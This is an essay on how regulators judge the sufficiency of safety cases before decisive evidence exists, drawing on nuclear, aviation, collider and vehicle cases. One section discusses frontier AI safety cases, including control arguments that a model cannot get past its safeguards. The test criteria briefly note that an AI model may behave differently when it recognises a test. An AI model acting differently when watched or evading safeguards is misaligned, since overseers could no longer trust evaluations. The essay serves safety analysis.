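# Whether regulators can judge a safety case insufficient before a decisive test

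## What a regulator is asked to judge

Some technologies, such as nuclear reactors, airliners and new medicines, need a regulator's permission before anyone may use them. Since 2024, researchers have proposed something similar for the most capable AI models. Usually only a long stretch of real use would settle whether a reactor or a drug is safe, but the regulator has to decide before then, based on tests, calculations and an argument connecting them to real use. Regulators can be wrong about whether a technology will fail. Whether they can tell when the argument for its safety is too weak is a narrower and possibly easier question.

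### A reactor nobody had built

At the end of May 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the design of NuScale Power's US460, a small reactor. A US460 plant would hold six modules of 77 megawatts each, with safety systems that work by convection and gravity. According to Power Magazine, the NRC staff had a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often the core would suffer damage by adding up the ways its parts could fail. The estimate was well below the figure for existing American plants. They also had results from performance tests on the steam generators and trials of the full system in NuScale's test facility.

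The file was complete and the results were good, but none of them came from operating experience, because nobody had built a US460. NuScale and a group of Utah utilities had planned a plant in Idaho but gave it up in November 2023. Utility Dive attributed the decision to cost, reporting that the target price of the power had risen toward $90 per megawatt-hour and too few utilities wanted it.

### The safety case

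In Britain the applicant has to turn such a file into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Sujan, Habli and colleagues reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016). They say the argument should show that the developer has identified all the risks, has controls for them, and has a way to check that the controls keep working.

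A single design feature can illustrate the parts of a safety case. Rolls-Royce SMR is developing a 470-megawatt reactor that the British government has chosen for a site at Wylfa in Wales. The design puts bearings under the reactor building to isolate it from earthquakes. In a hypothetical safety case for this feature, not taken from the company's text, the claim might be that the building stays intact in any earthquake up to a stated size. The argument would be that the bearings absorb enough of the ground's motion to keep the forces on the building below what its structure can take. The evidence would be load tests on bearings, calculations of how the building responds, and inspection records showing that the installed bearings match the tested ones. The context would be this site, this range of earthquakes and a working life of at least 60 years.

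In November 2026 the construction firm Skanska finished a demonstrator of the pedestal for these bearings. According to World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026), Skanska said that it had proved the method of making the pedestals off site. This evidence about manufacture supports the step from tested parts to installed parts but not the step from bearings to reduced forces, though a reader could easily credit it to both. Engineers call a specific reason to doubt a step a defeater. For example, if the bearings stiffen with age, load tests on new ones do not show how they will perform in year fifty.

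The practice of requiring safety cases grew out of accidents. A 1957 fire at Windscale, in a reactor that made plutonium, led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early statutes, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to that year. Today the conditions of a site licence under the Act require the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety and to review it periodically, according to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Because the safety case must be adequate, the duty depends on the quality of the argument rather than on whether a document exists. Legislation on chemical plants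 followed the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy, and North Sea oil platforms came under a safety case requirement after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its procurement standard in 1996.

Under the older approach, regulators wrote technical rules and checked that applicants had followed them. An inspector can quickly see whether an applicant has met each rule, but not whether the rules cover the danger, and with a new technology they may well not. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets the goal and the applicant has to work out how to show that the system meets it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Safety cases put the work on the developer, who tends to know the technology better, and they cope with change. They are also less consistent, because whether a case passes depends on the judgement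 of whoever reads it, and a poor case will sometimes get through. Many regimes mix the two approaches. The NRC's finding on the US460 followed the rulebook approach in form, since it stated that the design meets the agency's requirements, but the staff also looked hardest at the parts that mattered most for risk.

### Safe, shown to be safe, and permitted

A decision about a reactor combines the questions of whether the reactor is safe, whether the safety case shows that it is safe, and whether to permit it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) separated these questions unusually clearly in its handling of the Rolls-Royce design. In one notice to the company, ONR said that the work on faults had mostly dealt with the reactor at power. The analysis of the fuel route, which includes the spent fuel pool, was less well developed, although a fault there could have significant radiological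 consequences. ONR asked for a fuller demonstration. It did not call the fuel route dangerous, and it did not need to believe that it was in order to make the request.

ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR*, a report on the second of three steps, is similarly careful. The assessor had found no fundamental shortfall that could prevent construction, "subject to" suitable and sufficient supporting evidence. At that stage ONR expected to finish the last step in December 2026. Permission to build is separate. Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, has ruled the design "justified", meaning that its benefits outweigh its detriments at a general level, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Rolls-Royce SMR gains justification* explains that this is not a permit to build. In America, NuScale's customers can cite the approval of its design when they apply for a licence, but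 Nuclear News' *NRC approves NuScale uprated SMR design* (2025) notes that the approval does not ensure they will get one.

A safety case is insufficient if it does not justify its conclusion, whether or not the system is safe. The Rolls-Royce fuel route may turn out to be safe, in which case ONR was assessing a weak case for a safe system. A system can also have a sound case, built carefully from the best knowledge of its time, and still be destroyed by a mechanism that nobody had yet discovered.

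The RAF's Nimrod XV230 was unsafe, and its safety case was also bad. The Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturers had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence that concluded the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, lists the case's faults in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing it. About 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly mitigated at sign-off. Haddon-Cave already knew which hazard had mattered, which makes it easier to be severe. But a reader at sign-off could have counted the open risks, and the count was reason enough to send the document back without predicting the fire.

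### Who loses when the evidence runs out

A regulator can send a safety case back only if weak evidence counts against the applicant. In safety case regimes it does, because the applicant bears the burden of proof and so loses when the evidence does not settle the question. Buhl and colleagues write that a system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. According to *Legal framework of nuclear power*, a briefing from the IET, a British engineering institution, ONR issues a nuclear site licence only when it is completely satisfied on every licensing issue.

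Under that rule, a regulator who finds the case insufficient can refuse approval on that basis alone. If the burden is reversed, so that a product stays in use until somebody shows that it does harm, the same finding is not enough to remove it. The regulator must then prove danger, which is much harder and may be impossible before anyone has been hurt. Buhl and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement for AI, in which developers must submit safety cases but the regulator cannot restrict a system based on them.

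### Four outcomes, mostly invisible

The regulator approves or refuses, and the system is safe or unsafe, which gives four outcomes.

| | The system is safe | The system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator approves** | Correct approval: use continues without a serious failure | False approval: looks the same as a correct one until the system fails |
| **Regulator refuses** | False refusal: nobody finds out | Correct refusal: nobody finds out |

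A mistaken approval is the only kind of decision that ever becomes obvious, and only after the system fails. The Nimrod flew for decades with fuel lines close to hot pipes before an accident exposed the danger. Regulators learn very little from refusals, because a refused system does not run. Sometimes another country approves the system, and its record there shows whether the refusal was right. If the applicant instead changes the design and reapplies, the new system's record doesn't show whether the original was safe.

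An invented example shows how much the visible record can hide. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 designs, 10 of which are unsafe. It approves 80, including 4 unsafe ones, and refuses 20, including 14 safe ones. It has performed poorly, approving 40 per cent of the unsafe designs (4 of 10) and refusing about 16 per cent of the safe ones (14 of 90). Now suppose each unsafe design has a one-in-four chance of failing in its first ten years, independently of the others. On average, one of the 80 approved designs would fail in that time. But there is about a 32 per cent chance (0.75 to the fourth power) that none would, and the regulator would then appear to have made no mistakes. Nobody could work out either error rate from the visible record.

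A decisive test is a trial or event whose result would settle whether a system is safe in the conditions that matter. Such a test is easy to arrange for a footbridge. Engineers load the deck with tanks of water heavier than any crowd that could fit on it and measure the effect. If the bridge holds, it can carry a crowd, though whether it will still be sound after thirty years of rust needs another test. For a reactor, the equivalent would be something like sixty years of operation, including earthquakes and operator errors, and no regulator can have that before granting the first licence. The decisive event can also be an accident, as the fire was for the Nimrod.

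### What "reliably" could mean

The obvious definition of a regulator who judges safety cases well is one who makes few false approvals and few false refusals. Nobody can measure those error rates directly where failures are rare and refusals leave no evidence of whether they were correct, and the literature on safety cases reflects this difficulty. In 2016, Sujan and colleagues noted a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues still found little empirical evidence either way, although practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective.

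Whether reviewers agree is easier to measure than whether they are right. Two teams can review the same safety case without conferring and then compare verdicts. If one team passes the case and the other fails it, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may still both be wrong, because they may share a blind spot. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Two auditors who worked this way would nearly always agree, even about an inadequate safety case.

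A reviewer might also count as reliable if they decide correctly given what anyone knew, or could have found out, at the time. This meaning best fits judging a case insufficient, because the reviewer is assessing an argument they can read in full rather than the future. ONR was right to ask for more on the fuel route, however the reactor turns out. But somebody has to say what a competent reviewer would have concluded, and people tend to ask only after an accident, when the answer seems obvious.

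### The same idea for frontier AI

Two papers of 2024 carried the safety case over to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, borrowed the method from the British industries that Sujan and colleagues had reviewed. The developer would submit the case, and a regulator or industry committee would judge it. They sorted the possible arguments into four types:

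- inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting;
- control: it could not get past the safeguards around it;
- trustworthiness: it could cause one but reliably behaves as intended;
- deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers vouch for it.

For an inability argument, for example, a red team (testers who look for ways to cause harm with the model) devises tasks that any dangerous system could complete. The developer then shows that the model fails them even after training meant to make it succeed. Buhl and colleagues sketched such a case for a model open to anyone with a free account, but did not claim that a case like this would be sufficient.

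The two papers also show how much "insufficient" depends on the standard. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent over the period of deployment as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at one in ten million per year for an event that kills 1,000 people or more. If the deployment lasts a year, those figures differ by a factor of 10,000. Both are only illustrations, but the same evidence could meet one and fall far short of the other, so a reviewer cannot call a case insufficient until somebody has said how much risk is acceptable.

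Clymer and colleagues wanted outside experts to file an opposing "risk case", so the reviewer would hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Their larger complaint is that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, with testing only one step among many, whereas AI safety cases rely on the developer's failure to find a problem once the model exists. That seems a fair description of the inability argument in particular. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, and then on trustworthiness as models grew stronger. They also rated example arguments on practicality, strength and how well each would hold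 up for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

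## What a record without failures can prove

An inability argument depends on testers having looked for a dangerous capability and not found it. Most safety cases rely somewhere on a clean record like this, a run of tests or use in which nobody saw a relevant failure. The strength of this evidence depends on the record's length, and also on what the tests could have caught, which is harder to quantify than length.

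### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p each time anyone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that fits comfortably with a clean run, statisticians usually ask when such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

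After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1 per cent. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but a system with a rate above 1 per cent would complete 300 trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. Lowering the bound tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

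The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. When the report came out, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its death rate was about 230 per 100 million miles, some 200 times the human rate. Google's record was therefore consistent with cars much safer than human drivers and with cars a hundred times more dangerous.

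The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, the carmaker Volvo and Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, all relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the formula above, and it matters little for an estimate based on 96 deaths.

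By the same arithmetic, a bigger fleet of 2,500 cars could cover the distance in six months, but the public would be sharing the road with 2,500 unproven cars. The test miles also have to resemble the conditions the cars will face in use. A thousand laps of one test track are not a thousand independent trials, and miles driven without snow don't show that a car is safe in snow. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), an exchange among safety engineers on a mailing list, Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated because engineers have since explored many more limits to this kind of calculation.

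### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target is far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the usual requirement for critical equipment on an airliner as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They don't think this excessive, because it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years with about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and the equipment is only one of many critical systems on board. Those figures imply that the whole fleet will fly about 100 million hours in its lifetime. By the rule of three, demonstrating the target takes three billion hours without a failure, about thirty times that total.

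Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked at a target ten times stricter, under which a system may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say testers can rarely afford more than ten.

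Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result differently. They imagined an observer with no initial opinion about a program, who watches it run for T hours without a failure. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it survives another t hours is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more and about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a million. An observer can draw more confidence from the same record only by starting out more confident. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running a million hours without a failure, must believe roughly the same thing before the test begins.

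Such a belief needs evidence of its own. A developer might cite a method that has worked on every earlier project, but if an observer starts out ignorant of how often the method succeeds, ten successes in ten projects still leave a one-in-twelve chance that it fails on the next. A mathematical proof can help, but it applies to a formal description of the program, which may not match the world the program runs in.

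Developers can also learn from failures by fixing each bug they find and using the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common bugs show up before rare ones, so each new fix takes more testing and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the developer needs another long run without failures to rule that out.

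### Backups that fail together

Engineers often build reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding spares. With software, three teams might each write their own version of a program, and the computer would take a majority vote of the outputs. Suppose each version fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent. Two versions then fail together on about three runs in a trillion. If the program runs once a second, the system fails about once in 90 million hours, and nobody had to test it for nearly that long.

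The calculation depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent an hour. Knight and Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are hard for everyone, so even teams that never speak to each other tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

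Testing for independence is as hard as testing the whole system. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a tester could run the system for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that it is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

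Testing can work for systems that act rarely and run quickly in the laboratory. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program takes one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, about 16 months of testing would reach the flight target. A flight control computer lacks this advantage because it takes ten or more inputs every second. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheaper computers have made very large simulated test runs practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the software that checks the results is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set any fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

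The guidance for certifying airliner software set no failure probability. It said that no available method gave results anyone could trust to the required level, and it prescribed good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that following good practice doesn't show that a particular program meets the target. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is very difficult. Under 1991 draft guidance for Britain's nuclear inspectors, a plant's safety analysis could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its test results. A plant that needed greater reliability had to have a separate safety mechanism. Johnson and Butler, in *Design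 for Validation*, would address the problem earlier, by choosing designs with few enough interacting parts for engineers to analyse.

### Faults that no test can find

The rule of three assumes that the tests could have caught the failure. An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a hidden fault, and each test has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the fault if it exists. The chance that the fault exists and escapes ten tests is 0.1 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.0001. Dividing this by the total chance of ten clean tests, about 0.9, gives a probability of roughly 0.01 per cent that a system with ten clean tests has the fault.

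Now suppose that half of such faults are invisible to every test, perhaps because the testers and the designers made the same wrong assumption about how people will use the system. The tests work as before on the other half. The chance of an invisible fault starts at 0.05, and clean tests cannot reduce it. The probability that the system has a fault therefore never falls below 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9), or about 5.3 per cent.

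| Clean tests | Chance of a fault, if tests can find all faults | Chance of a fault, if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5.3% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 5.3% |

With the blind spot, any number of clean tests provides no more evidence than a single clean test without it. The testers can't tell from their results whether their tests have the blind spot, because a clean run looks the same either way. A different kind of test would help much more than repeating the same ones. If it had a one-in-two chance of finding the faults the others miss, one clean result would bring the 5.3 per cent down to about 2.7.

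### When the argument is wrong

A regulator who can't have a billion hours of testing usually gets a calculation instead. A calculated risk of one in a billion, however, applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the possibility of argument failure into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

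P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report claims that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, which makes up nearly all of the total and brings it to about a thousand times the claimed risk.

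A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption, judging by published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Neither figure measures mistakes in risk assessments, for which Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics.

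Mistakes can enter through the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test used a model that left out the reactions of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and rechecking the arithmetic would not have helped them. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age from its heat was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay.

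Ord and colleagues say that when the claimed risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. They also apply the formula to their own method. If there were a 90 per cent chance that their method was wrong and the report's figure was right, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

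The weak point in the calculation is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate that risk and the total depends heavily on it. If the reader in the example had put that risk at one in a million, the total would have been two in a billion, hardly worse than the report claimed. A flaw in the argument is not in itself a reason to expect disaster. A regulator would need to estimate that risk to say how dangerous the system is, but the chance of a flaw is enough to conclude that the report has not justified its figure of one in a billion.

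### Colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State might make strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused high-energy collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk.

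In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however often planets are destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and their new upper limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the old one. The safety case for RHIC had been insufficient, even though the collider was, as far as anyone can tell, safe.

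The worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it might create dangerous black holes. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Known physics implies that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would already have caused the feared damage. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered this much stronger than a single argument, because a mistake in one part would not necessarily invalidate the others.

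They still did not think it settled the question. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no argument for a figure that low, but they had none for a higher one either, so their conclusion depends on putting the burden of proof on the collider's defenders. That seems reasonable when the experiment could destroy the Earth.

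The published analysis concluded that there was no risk of any significance but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in spoken remarks at a conference. An analysis cannot justify that much confidence, because even the chance of having miscopied an equation is higher.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew and failed often enough for people to compare estimates of its risk with what happened. In the early 1980s, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, found that working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100.

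The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last launch. By the rule of three, those flights ruled out loss rates above about 1 in 8, but not lower ones. Supporting the managers' figure would have taken 300,000 flights without a loss. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of the earliest flights using what the agency had since learned about the vehicle, and got roughly 1 in 10. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 8 per cent, so the early crews had been lucky, but not extraordinarily so. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

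The retrospective figure is also a calculation, made by analysts who knew which parts had failed. But it differs from the managers' estimate by a factor of about 10,000, which is far too much for better arithmetic to explain. The managers' figure left out ways the vehicle could fail.

### Reactors and airliners

Nuclear regulators also rely on calculated risks. Westinghouse put the chance of a core melt in its AP1000 reactor at 4.2 in ten million per year, or about one melt in 2.4 million years of operation. By the rule of three, confirming that from experience would take about seven million reactor-years without a core melt. A fleet of 400 identical AP1000s would need nearly 18,000 years to accumulate that many.

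Downer and Ramana argue that no assessment can support a claim of reliability this high (*Empires built on sand*, 2020). Engineers have to infer it from tests on components and models of how the components interact, and at one failure in millions of years, even a small error in a test or model matters. The errors may concern the metal, the operators, the local geology or the climate decades from now. Downer and Ramana add that what engineers don't know affects the reactor as well as the estimate, because a failure mechanism nobody thought of is missing from the calculation and the design has no protection against it.

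The AP1000 reactor's emergency cooling shows the difficulty. Older designs depend on pumps and outside power, which failed at Fukushima in 2011. In the AP1000, water from a tank on the roof runs down over the steel containment vessel while air rises past it, carrying away heat. This should work without outside power for up to 72 hours. The design removes a known weakness, but it also gives up decades of experience with pumps. Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive, argued that the openings that let the air through make a radioactive leak more likely and more serious.

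According to Downer and Ramana, most engineers get their reliability figures by counting failures in service. This approach suits airliners because thousands of similar aircraft fly millions of hours a year and investigators study every crash. Each new model also keeps much of the last, so part of the earlier models' long record applies to it. Reactors are few, their designs vary, and they never accumulate enough years of service to confirm the figures claimed for them. Littlewood and Strigini agree that engineers can reach very high reliability, and have reason to trust it, by making small changes and leaving each in service long enough to build up a record. They warn that this reasoning weakens as systems become more complex, because strengthening one part can shift the strain to another.

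Downer and Ramana also point out that serious reactor accidents have happened far more often than official assessments predicted. The usual reply is that Chernobyl and Fukushima were special cases that reveal little about other reactors. This is partly fair, because nobody claimed the AP1000's figures applied to a 1970s Soviet reactor. But the older assessments relied on the same kind of reasoning as the AP1000's, and the people who made them did not know which special case would occur.

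Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment have better replies. The method is useful even if nobody believes the final figure, because it shows engineers which failures contribute most to the risk, so they can fix those first. The NRC staff used risk this way to decide which parts of NuScale's design to examine most closely. Parts of an assessment can also be checked. Ord and colleagues recommend comparing a model's predictions for small, common failures with the record, and pumps and power lines fail often enough for that. A good match supports the component figures, though it can't reveal an interaction that the model leaves out. Engineers can also guard against some of what they don't know by building a structure stronger than they think it needs to be.

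A more basic defence is that a decision has to rest on something. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that nobody had large statistical trials to draw on before *Challenger* either, and that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement. When doing nothing also carries risks, they have no alternative to such estimates. This justifies using a rough estimate, but not treating it as precise. Downer and Ramana object largely to the second practice. They say that American emergency plans prepare for minor leaks but not for a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, because regulators treat the calculated chance of one as too small to plan for.

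Researchers also disagree about how to express the doubt. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wanted every reliability claim to come with a stated level of confidence. Downer and Ramana find it almost nonsensical to be 99.9999999 per cent sure that a reactor won't fail but only 80 per cent sure that this number is right, since the second doubt should already be part of the first. The formula from Ord and colleagues does combine them, and the 20 per cent chance of being wrong then far outweighs the one-in-a-billion chance of failure, unless there is a separate reason to think the reactor would be safe anyway. Under either approach, a regulator reviewing the AP1000 can use the assessment to find the design's weak points, decline to rely on its estimate of one core melt in 2.4 million years, and ask whether the reactor would still be acceptable at a much higher risk.

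## When a test can stand in for real use

The AP1000's reliability figure comes largely from tests on parts of the reactor, and somebody had to judge that the parts would behave the same way in a working plant. Trevor Pinch, a sociologist of technology, called this step projection in *Testing – One, Two, Three … Testing!* (1993). A test shows only how something performed in the test, and projecting the result to real use makes sense only if the two settings are similar in the ways that matter. No two settings are identical, so somebody has to decide which differences are harmless, and the test result doesn't settle that. Harry Collins and Pinch later wrote that the crucial question is "how similar is the test to the actual use?" (quoted in *The Naked Launch*, UNC Charlotte course notes on the *Challenger* accident).

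### Missile tests

In *From Kwajalein to Armageddon?* (1989), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a dispute in which both sides accepted the test results. American forces tested their long-range missiles by firing them from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic to the Soviet Union. Critics argued that gravity and weather differ along that route, so missiles that landed accurately at Kwajalein might all miss in the same direction in a war. Crews also moved each test missile from its silo to the range and fitted it with instruments, so it differed slightly from the missiles they would have fired in a war. Defenders replied that they understood gravity well enough to correct for the change of route, but nobody could check this by firing a missile at the Soviet Union.

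*Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) describes a similar dispute over American interceptors, which destroy incoming warheads by colliding with them. In the flight tests of the late 1990s, the defenders knew what the target was, when it would come and from which direction. The target carried a GPS transmitter or a radar beacon because no suitable radar could track its early flight without help. The Pentagon's director of testing told Congress that the decoys looked very different from the warhead to the interceptor's infrared sensor. One of the three interception attempts between October 1999 and July 2000 hit its target.

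President Clinton put off deployment that September, saying he didn't have enough confidence in the technology. Spinardi adds that even three hits would hardly have justified deployment. Three successes in three attempts are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent, by the formula behind the rule of three. That figure applies only to targets with beacons and easy decoys.

The Bush administration then deployed interceptors, arguing partly that engineers would learn by doing. Spinardi found that the tests became less demanding instead. Politicians and the public judged the whole programme by each test flight, which gave the agency in charge a reason to avoid failures. Its engineers learned less from the easier tests.

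### Five criteria for a decisive test

These disputes suggest five criteria:

- The same system: the tested article matches the ones people will use, including its history since it left the factory.
- The same conditions: the test resembles real use in its surroundings, its users and its length.
- The same stakes: nobody behaves differently because it is a test. Operators may be more alert in a drill than on an ordinary night shift, and an AI model that recognises a test may change its behaviour.
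- Enough trials: there are enough independent results to rule out luck.
- A causal theory: an explanation links the test result to later performance.

Only real use could meet the first three completely. A causal theory makes up for some of the gaps, because it shows which differences matter and in which direction. Engineers can test a footbridge with tanks of water because the deck bends the same amount under a given weight of water or people. The theory also has to cover the failure in question. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it swayed alarmingly because pedestrians adjusted their steps to its sideways movement, an effect that tanks of water would not have reproduced.

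### Why crash tests work

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that scientific regulation depends on a causal theory, and their clearest example is the car crash test. Under American standards, cars are mostly tested at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), and Europe's Euro NCAP programme uses a similar speed. Real crashes happen at every speed, but a test at one speed also provides evidence about slower crashes. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so a slower crash, with its gentler deceleration, involves less force. A car that protects its passengers at 56 km/h should therefore also protect them at 40 km/h.

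Data from real crashes support this projection from tests to real use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs its own crash tests in America, found that in real frontal crashes, drivers of cars with its top rating were 46 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars with its lowest rating. Crashes are also common enough for investigators to notice when a test misses something.

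A car that protects people in a crash at one speed may not protect them at a lower speed. In the 1990s, American rules required cars to protect an unbelted man of average size at 30 miles per hour, and manufacturers met this requirement with powerful airbags. The force of these airbags did not shrink with the speed of the car, and in slow crashes some of them killed children and small adults who were sitting close to them. The American road safety agency put the toll at more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008.

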